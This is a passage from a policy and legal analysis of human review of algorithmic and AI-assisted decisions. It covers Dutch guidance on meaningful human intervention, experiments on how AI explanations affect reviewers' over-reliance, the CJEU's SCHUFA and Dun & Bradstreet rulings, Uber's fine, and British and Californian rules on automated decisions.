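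The Dutch data protection authority gives more detail on the reviewer's working conditions. It consulted on a draft in March 2025 and published its final guidance that July. The guidance concerns the EU's general data protection law rather than the AI Act. It explains how to make human intervention more than a token gesture, under the headings of people, technology and design, process, and governance.

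*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, discusses what a person can add to an algorithm's assessment. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. The reviewer can correct the assessment only if she can see such information and is allowed to act on it. She also needs a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. If no one person has both that understanding and expertise in the decision itself, the draft suggests using a team.

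Under "technology and design", the draft discusses how the screen influences the reviewer. A red risk score can imply fraud before she has read anything, and what she sees first tends to affect how she interprets the rest. The draft suggests giving reviewers some cases without the algorithm's advice to keep the work from becoming routine. It also suggests adding randomly chosen people to those the algorithm has flagged, so that reviewers can't assume everyone on the list deserves suspicion.

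"Process" includes the point at which a person gets involved, her workload and her authority. The draft sets no minimum time per case, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it warns against daily targets. In one of its examples, a manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but he can't correct it because nobody has shown him how to change the system. The draft also warns that reviewers may not dare to contradict an algorithm if their employer punishes mistakes harshly.

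Under "Governance", the organisation is responsible for keeping human intervention meaningful over time. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the final version of the whitepaper calls for documented policies, training and continuous monitoring, including of override rates.

The guidance deals with workload and fear of blame, two of the main reasons Polish clerks left profiles unchanged. But it consists mostly of questions and sets no thresholds, so an organisation can answer every question and still have poor review. Override rates alone won't reveal poor review. The EDPS (2026) checklist is better on this point, because in it the EDPS suggests tracking the error detection rate alongside the override rate. The EDPS also tells organisations to reassess their oversight whenever they update the system,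 because an update can make reviewers' training obsolete.

In its 2025 paper, the EDPS proposed a more radical rule for systems whose recommendations people rely on heavily. The deployer should presume that such a system is automated and apply safeguards as if it operated without human involvement. This would remove the incentive to add a reviewer just for show, but it would leave open whether the reviewer should stay.

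### The case for deferring to the system

If a system is much more accurate than its reviewers, it may be better to let it decide. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the philosophical version of this view, which Lange calls AI preemptionism. According to this view, if a source is reliably right more often than you are, you will be right most often if you adopt its answer in place of your own, because mixing in your own judgement lowers your accuracy.

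Suppose a system gets 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right, a reviewer gets 800 right, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 230 cases. The system is right in 190 of these (950 × 0.2) and the reviewer in 40 (50 × 0.8). If she judges every case herself and overrides the system whenever she disagrees, she corrects 40 errors but adds 190, so 200 decisions are wrong, compared with 50 if she had approved every recommendation.

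An organisation in this position could drop nominal review, say openly that the system decides, publish the results of accuracy tests, and let people appeal to someone who assesses their case afresh. Nominal review of 1,000 cases at 20 minutes each takes as long as 333 one-hour full assessments, so dropping it would free time for many appeals. Green criticises government algorithms but also accepts mostly or fully automated decisions if the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

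But appeals alone would miss many errors. As Green notes, they place the burden on people a decision has already harmed, and many lack the knowledge or means to appeal. If appeals are as rare as the complaint about nH Predict alleges, 1,000 decisions would lead to only two appeals. The organisation would need to spend some of the saved time checking cases that nobody has appealed.

The first of three further reasons for keeping people involved is that a system's errors are often correlated. A system makes the same mistake about everyone of a certain kind, in every office that uses it, whereas officials tend to make different mistakes, so someone whom one official wrongly rejects may succeed with another. The Dutch draft mentions people whose address field is empty because the authorities keep their address secret for their protection. If the 50 errors in the example all concern such people,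 the system could be wrong about every one of them and still be 95% accurate overall.

Reviewers can easily correct an error like this once they know about it, but they are much less likely to discover it if they see only the form the system used, because the empty field may mislead them too. If the reviewer in the example makes 45 of the system's 50 errors herself, she can correct at most five. She is a more useful check if she has information the system lacks, such as a conversation with the applicant.

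Legitimacy is another reason for human review. Green argues that some decisions should respond to individual circumstances, and cites research in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones and found it dehumanising to be judged by an algorithm. Someone about to lose custody of a child may reasonably want to be heard by a person who could be persuaded, even if a system would make fewer mistakes on average. But this argument doesn't support nominal review, in which the reviewer lacks the time or authority to respond to what she hears.

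A system's track record covers only the kinds of cases it has been tested on. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2023 experiment in which AI made consultants faster on tasks within its abilities, but 19 percentage points less likely to be correct on a task just outside them. The model used is old, but new models have limits too, and users may not notice when a task is beyond them.

Lange therefore rejects full deference. He argues that a person should normally follow a system that is clearly more reliable than she is, but should hold back when the case is outside the domain where the system has proved reliable, when there are signs of bias or recurring errors, when an equally reliable source disagrees, or when she knows something relevant that the system probably did not consider.

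These conditions would change the result in the numerical example. Suppose that the reviewer overrides the system only when she has information it could not have had, and that she is right in 24 of the 30 cases where this happens. She then corrects 24 errors and adds six, which leaves 32 wrong decisions instead of 50. She needs time to find out about the applicant. She also needs the developer to tell her what kinds of cases it tested, because otherwise she can't know when a case falls outside them.

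## What should be disclosed, and does disclosure help?

Lange's reviewer can sensibly overrule a system only if she knows where it tends to go wrong. The person whose case she decides needs enough information to judge whether to challenge the result, and on what grounds. The public never sees individual files, so it needs figures on how the system and its reviewers perform overall.

### What the reviewer needs

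When a system recommends that a loan officer refuse an applicant, she needs the test results in the developer's documentation. She also needs to know how often the system is wrong for applicants with similar scores, and which facts about this applicant produced the score, so that she can check those facts against the file.

Many systems now also give her a written rationale, but an experiment led from Harvard Business School suggests that this does not help her spot bad advice. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which was run with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. In it, 228 screeners decided which of 48 health proposals should go on to the next round. Of the screeners, 72 were staff, judges or others connected with the programme, and the other 156 were mostly students. Each worked under two of three conditions,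 assigned at random: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or the same recommendation with a short rationale. All could read the full proposals, but a timer gave them two and a half minutes for each.

Screeners' decisions matched the AI's recommendations 54% of the time when they couldn't see them. Agreement rose to 73% with the bare recommendation and 75% when a rationale was added, so most of the increase came from the recommendation itself. The rationale did increase agreement when the AI rejected a proposal on subjective grounds, such as not being good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. Agreement with those rejections was 24% without AI, 44% with the bare recommendation and 56% with the rationale. When the AI rejected a proposal on objective grounds, such as having no prototype, the rationale made no significant difference. Experts were as susceptible to the AI's influence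 as the other screeners.

The extra agreement apparently did not lead to better decisions. In a later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), screeners did better with either kind of advice than without AI, but no better with rationales than with bare recommendations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which only bare recommendations improved decisions, and rationales led screeners to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The two versions therefore differ on whether advice with a rationale is better than no advice. Decisions were judged better if they were closer to the panel's opinion, which is itself partly a matter of taste.

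### When explanations reduce over-reliance

In other experiments, explanations did reduce over-reliance on AI advice when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. People also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them a larger bonus. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022), which reports these results, argues that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit.

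The same reasoning can explain both results, as an invented example shows. Suppose the loan officer would spend up to 100 minutes to prevent one wrong decision. She thinks one recommendation in ten is wrong and that a check would reveal 80% of the errors. A check is then worth 100 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 minutes to her. She skips it if it takes 40 minutes, but does it if the explanation points her to the right line of a bank statement and cuts the time to five. If fluent prose instead convinces her that only one recommendation in 50 is wrong, a check is worth 1.6 minutes to her and she skips even the five-minute check.

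An explanation therefore reduces over-reliance if it makes errors much easier to find, and increases it if it mainly makes the advice more convincing. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which checking the AI's summary and explanation of a text was as hard as doing the reading task without them, and people accepted the AI's answer. In the Harvard experiment, a screener could look up whether a proposal had a prototype, but could not tell from any passage whether the proposal was good enough.

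In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied explanations separately from links to sources. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Participants correct when the AI was wrong | Participants correct when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 67.2% |
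| Explanation | 17.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 79.9% |

Sources alone were best for catching errors. But if the AI is right in a share *q* of cases, people with both get more answers right overall than people with sources alone when

79.9*q* + 23.1(1 − *q*) > 73.4*q* + 31.8(1 − *q*),

which means *q* > 0.57, assuming that they behave the same way whatever the AI's accuracy. An office with a fairly accurate system could therefore add explanations, see total accuracy rise and not notice that its reviewers now catch fewer errors.

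The sources in this experiment were real and mostly relevant, which is not always true of sources given by language models. Still, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, compared with 24.2% if they had sources but opened none. This difference may exist only because more careful people open more links. Explanations that contradicted themselves also helped, because some participants noticed the contradiction and rejected the answer.

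*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) studied 101 American radiologists and found that step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 raised their accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI and by 7.2 points over a diagnosis without reasoning. But GPT-4 was itself right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75%), and the reasoning had no significant effect in cases where the format made no difference to whether GPT-4 was right. The reasoning also did not help radiologists resist bad advice. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they followed the diagnosis about 30% of the time with either format. With a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, they followed the top one 80% of the time.

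Checking an explanation also takes knowledge. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Duhaime and colleagues tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on diagnosing skin conditions. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that wrong AI answers reduced lay people's accuracy by 14.6% when given without an explanation and by 21.1% with a written one. The physicians were better at resisting bad explanations. Explanations gave them a more realistic sense of when they were right, but did not significantly improve their accuracy compared with seeing the answer alone. A clerk who must judge a medical report may be closer to the lay people than to the physicians.

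Some reviewers may not want an explanation. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers. They often declined to see why an AI system rated one borrower riskier than another, although the reason could have revealed discrimination by race or gender. They declined most often when their bonuses depended on repayment.

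A deployer should therefore test an explanation before relying on it as a safeguard. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of whether a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. An office could run a similar test by planting the same errors in recommendations shown with and without the explanation, then comparing how many its reviewers catch.

Any percentage shown on the screen should also be tested. In the Harvard experiment, GPT-4 gave each proposal a percentage chance of passing, but Lane and colleagues caution that these figures reflect how the model has learned to express certainty and are not probabilities. A loan officer would learn more from a statement such as "we reassessed 200 refusals at this score and 30 were wrong" than from a percentage of this kind.

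### What the affected person needs

Someone refused a loan needs to know that software advised on the decision, how much weight its advice carried, and which facts or judgements they could dispute. The EU's Court of Justice addressed part of this in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet said its method was a trade secret.

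The Court ruled that a company in this position must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because the person could not understand it. It might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The trade-secret objection has some force, since a competitor could copy a scoring method and applicants could game it. But a customer can check whether a missed payment was really hers without learning the weight of every variable. Under the Court's ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't rule out access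 in advance whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian rule generally did.

The Dutch data protection regulator issued draft guidelines in April 2026 on the right to an explanation of automated decisions. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the draft rejects general worries about secrecy or people gaming the system as grounds for withholding information. An organisation must identify a concrete interest that withholding would protect, and tell the person that it has limited the explanation and why. The draft recommends giving a short overview, with further detail available. It also advises against words such as "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court had found unclear.

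Telling people what would have changed the result is useful, but an organisation can choose which change to mention. A bank might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with €300 more income a month, when she would also have got it without a missed payment in May. If the bank has her income right but she did pay on time in May, only the second explanation would show her the mistake. The explanation should therefore cover the influential facts most likely to be wrong or incomplete. It should also be specific. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the lay people in the skin study found vague or generic explanations more convincing. An applicant who reads that her "overall profile" fell short may similarly conclude that the bank must be right.

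An organisation that refuses an applicant because of a score may be unable to explain that score. Boardman and Lölfing's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* recounts this concern from an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court noted that a lender would probably not know how the agency had calculated its score, so if the agency did not have to explain it, the applicant might get no explanation from anyone.

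These GDPR rights concern automated decisions, so an organisation may argue that they do not apply because a person decided. That argument does not work against Article 86 of the AI Act, which covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" the output of most kinds of high-risk system. If such a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Colorado and California have their own rules on notice.

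Article 86 rightly requires deployers to explain the AI system's role in a decision, but a deployer could respond with a stock phrase. A Polish job centre could have written that the profile supported the clerk, who took the final decision. This would have been legally correct, but the jobseeker would still not have known how rarely clerks changed a profile. To learn how much the software's advice influenced the decision, a jobseeker needs to know what the reviewer saw, what the reviewer had the power to change and how often reviewers in that office disagree with the software.

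### What the public needs

Many governments now list their systems in algorithm registers. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched early ones in 2020, the Dutch government opened a national register in 2022, and Britain has a standard template that central government departments must use. A typical entry names the system and the office responsible for it, and describes the system's purpose, the data it uses and the role people play in the decision. With a good register, a group like Panoptykon can at least find out that a system exists without having to sue.

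Government registers are incomplete. Authorities may fail to enter systems or may withhold sensitive ones, such as police tools, and most private employers and insurers have no duty to register theirs. Entries also tend to describe the intended procedure. The entry "A clerk reviews every profile" would have been true of the Polish system but would not have shown how short the interviews were.

Deployers should therefore publish how many recommendations their systems make, the override rate, and the reversal rate, which is the share of challenged decisions that change. As the nH Predict dispute shows, the reversal rate means little without the number of challenges. Separate figures for each office and group of people would help reveal gaps like the one between Black and white defendants in Kentucky, though deployers may have to merge very small groups to protect privacy.

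Once a figure is public, managers have a reason to improve the figure instead of the decisions. In the better of the two offices in the earlier table, reviewers override 20 of 1,000 recommendations, and 84 decisions are still wrong. If newspapers mocked its 2% override rate, the manager might demand 5%. If staff then picked the 30 extra overrides at random, about three would correct errors and 27 would replace correct recommendations with wrong decisions. The office would look more independent, but its wrong decisions would rise to about 108. It could also lower its reversal rate by settling strong complaints before anyone rules on them, or by making it harder to complain.

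These risks are a reason to publish more than one figure. An outside body could plant errors in the AI's recommendations, or reassess a random sample of cases, and publish the share of errors that reviewers caught. Reviewers would barely raise that share by overriding more recommendations at random. The office should also count settled complaints as reversals, and nobody should set a target for overrides.

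### A notice for a refused loan

The following notice uses invented figures. It includes the bank's override rate so that the applicant can see how rarely its staff depart from the score. The six-minute figure would have to come from the bank's records, not from a standard text.

> We have refused your application for a loan of €8,000. A scoring program gave you 44 points out of 100, and it recommends refusal below 50. A missed card payment in May 2026 lowered your score most, followed by the short time you have spent in your current job. Without the missed payment, you would have scored 53 and the program would not have recommended refusal. A loan officer made the final decision. She saw the score first and then spent six minutes on your application and bank statements. She could have approved the loan but agreed with the recommendation. Last year our loan officers approved 3 in every 100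 applications that the program recommended refusing. If our record of the missed payment is wrong, if we should know the reason for it, or if you think we overlooked anything else, you can write to us within 30 days. A different loan officer, who will not see the score or the first decision, will then reassess your application and can approve it.

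## When do European and British law treat advice as a decision?

The main European rule on automated decisions, Article 22 of the GDPR, covers only decisions that a machine makes alone. In the EU, much therefore depends on whether the officer or the score made the decision in the invented notice about a refused loan. The officer spent six minutes on the application and agreed with the score, and the bank would say that she made the decision. The applicant could reply that the score made it, because officers there go against the score in only 3 of every 100 recommended refusals.

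### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice reads this right as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

There are three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and sets safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side of the case and contest the result. They are also entitled to information about the logic involved, which was the subject of the *Dun & Bradstreet* case.

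An applicant has all these protections if a program refuses her loan by itself, but on a literal reading of the law she has none if the program recommends refusal and an employee clicks "confirm", because the decision is then partly human. Green criticised this loophole, and Noguera (2024) notes in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that companies generally understood the law this way until 2023.

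One way to close this gap is to look at what the reviewer does. In joint guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a company can't avoid Article 22 by involving a person who has no real influence on the result. Another way is to ask whether producing the recommendation was already a decision, as the Court of Justice did in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

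### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA sells scores that predict whether a person will pay her debts. It places her in a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes she will behave as they did. A woman known in the case as OQ applied for a loan, and the lender refused after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

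OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who declined to order SCHUFA to do more. She challenged the refusal in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, with the state as defendant and SCHUFA as an intervener. The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

If SCHUFA was right, the score was only a preparatory act. That description is reasonable in one respect, because a bank is free to lend to someone with a low score and may know things about her that SCHUFA does not. But treating the score as preparatory could leave the applicant without an explanation from anyone.

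The Court of Justice examined each condition of Article 22 in turn, starting with whether a score can be a "decision". The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says a decision "may include a measure", and the Court considered the concept broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation.

The next condition was that the decision be solely automated. The Court applied this condition to the calculation of the score, not the refusal of the loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was a form of automated profiling, so the condition was met. A bank employee had the final say on the loan, but that did not matter because she had played no part in calculating the score.

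The remaining question was how the score affected the applicant. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The Court of Justice concluded that the lender "draws strongly" on the score, which "plays a determining role" in whether it grants credit. Calculating the score was therefore a decision in its own right.

The Court refused to treat calculating the score as only a preparatory act because, with three parties involved, companies could then get around Article 22 by having one calculate the score and another sign the refusal. The applicant would suffer the effects of an automated procedure without the safeguards meant to accompany it.

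As a result, the law prohibits this kind of scoring unless one of the exceptions applies. The only possible exception in OQ's case depended on a German statute, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the statute was adequate, because it regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, written about two years later, reports that the Wiesbaden court had still not given its final judgment and that the German legislature was working on a new legal basis for scoring.

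### How strongly is "strongly"?

The Court set no percentage, and a high refusal rate alone does not show that a score determines the outcome. Suppose 200 people with low scores apply to a bank, which refuses 190 of them, or 95%. If loan officers who had not seen the scores would have refused 180 of those 190 anyway, the score changed the outcome for only ten people. If they would have refused 60, it changed the outcome for 130. The judgment refers to a low score that "leads" to refusal, which suggests that the score must make a difference, but the only evidence it mentions is how regularly refusals follow low scores.

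The test also misses advice that influences decisions without determining them. Few courts would say that Kentucky's judges followed the bail recommendation "in almost all cases", yet it changed many of their decisions.

It is less clear whether the judgment covers an organisation that calculates its own scores. The Court stressed that three parties were involved and that the bank could not explain SCHUFA's score, whereas an employer that ranks applicants with its own software can explain the ranking. But the Court's broad reading of "decision" does not depend on who calculates the score, and a rejected applicant is no better off if the software belongs to the employer. Noguera expects the ruling to affect health care, insurance, housing and employment.

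### Applying the test in Germany and Austria

German courts have disagreed about who must prove that a score played a determining role. Three regional courts ruled against SCHUFA. The Leipzig court held that an abstract risk of the score having a determining influence was enough. The Bamberg court relied on letters from banks and on the fact that firms pay for the score. It prohibited SCHUFA from calculating the claimant's score solely by automated means and awarded the claimant €1,000. The Bayreuth court presumed that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA could show otherwise, found that it had not, and awarded €3,000 for several violations. According to PayTechLaw, SCHUFA said it would appeal against all three judgments.

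The higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg took the opposite approach in 2025. They pointed out that the Court of Justice had not established a general presumption, and required claimants to prove that the score had determined the particular decision about them. They also noted that German law obliges lenders to consider other matters, such as income and assets. The claimants lost because they had not given enough detail.

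These courts found only that the claimants had failed to prove the score's role, not that banks ignore it. But an applicant can rarely prove its role, because the bank has the records that would show how often its staff lend to people with low scores. The legal duty to consider income is also weak evidence of what banks do in practice. Polish law, for example, gave clerks the final say over profiles, and they hardly ever used it. The higher courts are right that SCHUFA doesn't control how banks use its scores, and that a presumption could make it liable for a refusal unrelated to the score. A court could deal with this by asking the bank for its figures.

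PayTechLaw recommends that banks wanting to stay outside Article 22 show that they assess each case as a whole and that the score plays only a supporting role. A bank can do this by changing how its staff work or what they write down.

The Austrian data protection authority had an easier case in September 2025. According to the German site datenschutz-notizen, a consumer applied online for a contract with the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. The supplier had used a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The authority reconstructed the process, found that no human took part in the rejection, and held that the score was the decisive criterion.

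KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer, the consumer had not consented and no law authorised what it did, so none of the exceptions applied. The authority prohibited KSV1870 from calculating scores about the consumer for use in automated decisions unless the consumer consents. Article 22 also covered the supplier's own automated rejection, but the authority accepted it as necessary for entering into a contract and only reprimanded the supplier for failing to explain it properly.

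The contract exception thus allowed the company that rejected the consumer to automate the decision, but not the company that advised it. An energy supplier could therefore avoid the problem by calculating its own scores, which might be no fairer. The ruling also gives little guidance on how much a reviewer would have to do to change the result, since there was no reviewer in this case.

### Choosing whom to check

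Many public bodies use software to decide whose case an official should examine. The Dutch government asked the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, whether it needed new legislation to select tax returns this way. The authority's *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) interprets "decision" very broadly, as any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. Both selecting a return for a manual check and leaving it unselected are therefore decisions. If software marks 1% of applications as risky, it has also assigned a different profile to the other 99%.

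On this view, the size of the effect limits when Article 22 applies. An ordinary check takes some of the taxpayer's time and makes mistakes more likely to come to light, which the authority does not normally regard as a significant effect. The effect may be significant if the selection triggers an unannounced home visit, if the tax office shares the risk label with other agencies, or if the same person is selected repeatedly.

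The authority concluded that public bodies need no specific legislation to select cases with software, as long as an official then decides, with meaningful involvement, whether there should be any consequences. If the software alone decides on the consequences, they need a specific legal basis. The official has to know how the selection works and how it influences the final decision. The tax office must also tell taxpayers in their assessment that it used automated risk selection.

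This makes the official's review the main protection. If officials upheld nearly every suspicion the software raised, the reasoning in SCHUFA would suggest that the selection had become the decision. The authority gave only legal advice and did not investigate how Dutch officials treat the cases they receive. Its later guidance on human intervention covers their working conditions.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, also reads "decision" broadly. In its 2025 guidelines on how the GDPR interacts with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it accepts that showing a user certain content through a recommender system may be a decision under Article 22. The effect must still be significant. Suggesting a film is unlikely to meet that test, but a jobs site that never shows a vacancy to certain people might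 find it harder to argue that the effect is insignificant.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

Two Dutch cases against Uber show the difference between having no reviewer and having an ineffective one. In the earlier case, Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud, and the drivers challenged the deactivations. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that the court found no proof of meaningful human intervention for three of the four. Uber had not heard the drivers' side, and it could not show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

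In this case Uber had to prove that its review was real, whereas the higher German courts require the applicant to prove that a score was decisive. The legal questions are different, so both approaches may be correct. But Uber, unlike the drivers, had the records of what its reviewers did, so the case might well have ended differently if the drivers had carried the burden of proof.

In the later case, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The case began in 2020, when the French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by CNIL, the French data protection authority, explains that Uber's system suspended accounts for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently deactivated them for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". Drivers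 could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber also failed to inform drivers sufficiently about the automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations and appealed against the fine. There is no final court ruling yet.

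The authority found that the system's output took effect by itself, so it did not need to ask how strongly anyone relied on that output. A platform might try to avoid such a fine by having an employee approve each deactivation. The question in the earlier case was whether such approval is enough, and three of the four drivers won on it.

### Will the EU change Article 22?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would change Article 22. At present, a company's claim that it needed to automate a decision for a contract can be weakened if a human could have made the decision equally well. Under the proposal, that alone would no longer be enough to show that automation was unnecessary.

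Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposal to past disputes. They argue that it would have strengthened Uber's position against the four drivers, because Uber could have claimed that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with them. Another proposed change could let employers refuse a worker's request for personal data if the worker wants it for a purpose other than data protection, such as an employment dispute. This change would matter for advice as well as automated decisions, since people often need an organisation's records to prove that its reviewers just approve what the software recommends. The Institute is a trade union body, and the Commission presents the package as a simplification that would save up to €5 billion by 2029.

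The change to the contract exception would not affect when advice counts as a decision. It would also do little for an agency like KSV1870, which has no contract with the people it scores.

The change may not be adopted. In March, the digital rights network EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' first compromise text appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that the member states had discussed five such texts by June, so the first only indicates their final position. They agreed on that position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament should adopt its own position in February, after which the two sides can start negotiating. Until they agree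 on a new text, Article 22 applies unchanged.

### Britain's Article 22C

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. EU law prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applies, while British law now generally allows them if the organisation provides safeguards. Stricter rules remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

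The safeguards in Article 22C require the organisation to tell the person about the decision and enable her to make representations about it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British lender can therefore let a program refuse loans without showing that automation is necessary, as long as refused applicants can get a human to look at their case.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". European regulators had to read this test into Article 22, but the Act puts it in the statute, so rubber-stamping does not count as meaningful involvement. The Act does not define how much involvement is meaningful. It only requires anyone assessing this to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Article 22D allows the government to specify by regulation what does or does not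 qualify.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, said in its earlier guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation instead of applying it routinely, should take other factors into account, and must have the authority and competence to go against it. The loan officer in the invented notice had the authority, and she read the bank statements. But she saw the score first, had six minutes, and works in an office that follows 97% of recommended refusals. The bank would have a good argument that her involvement was meaningful if its records showed that officers had found something the program missed in the other 3% of cases, but not if those applicants were mostly friends of the branch manager.

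The British test depends on the reviewer's part in the final decision, whereas the Court in SCHUFA considered the part played by the score. British courts may take account of SCHUFA but do not have to follow it, because the judgment came after Britain had left the EU. The duty to consider profiling could support a similar argument, since a reviewer who relies almost entirely on a score may not be meaningfully involved. But even if that argument succeeded, the automated decision would be the lender's refusal, and the applicant would not necessarily have any rights against the agency that calculated the score.

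An organisation that can claim meaningful human involvement does not have to provide the safeguards in Article 22C, so it may still be tempted to add a reviewer for show. The temptation is smaller than in the EU, where a decision made without such involvement may be prohibited.

### The duty to inquire

British public bodies must also take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need for a decision, whether or not the decision is automated. The usual authority for this duty is *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1977). The education secretary had ordered a newly elected council to go ahead with its predecessor's plans for comprehensive schools, and the House of Lords ruled against him.

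The law firm Browne Jacobson applies this principle to councils in *AI in local decision making*. It warns that inputs a council does not fully understand and cannot easily question may shape its decisions. A council that cannot explain where a key input came from, or whether it was relevant and of good quality, may struggle to defend the decision in court.

Suppose a housing officer signs a list of 40 applicants that software has ranked by need. One applicant's file contains a doctor's letter that the software could not read and the officer did not open. The applicant could argue that the officer failed to make reasonable inquiries, without having to prove that the ranking was a decision or that the officer's involvement was not meaningful. The officer's formal power to change the list would not rebut this argument, which concerns what she knew when she signed.

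But the duty is not very demanding. A public body largely decides how much to investigate, and a court will normally intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Officials may also rely on advice from others, and a council that had tested the software on similar cases could argue that this was a reasonable step. If a claim succeeds, the council usually has to decide again, and it may reach the same result. Applicants must also act fast, since the time limit for judicial review in England and Wales is generally three months. Those turned down by a private bank or employer cannot use the *Tameside* argument.

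## How do American rules treat advice that a person approves?

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22, so an applicant's rights depend on her state and the kind of decision. California and Colorado each have broad rules on automated advice that start on 1 January 2027. California regulates a tool only if it replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making, while Colorado may also regulate a tool that only influences the person who decides.

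### California's replacement test

California's regulations under its consumer privacy law apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a tool does this if the business uses its output to make the decision without human involvement.

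Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

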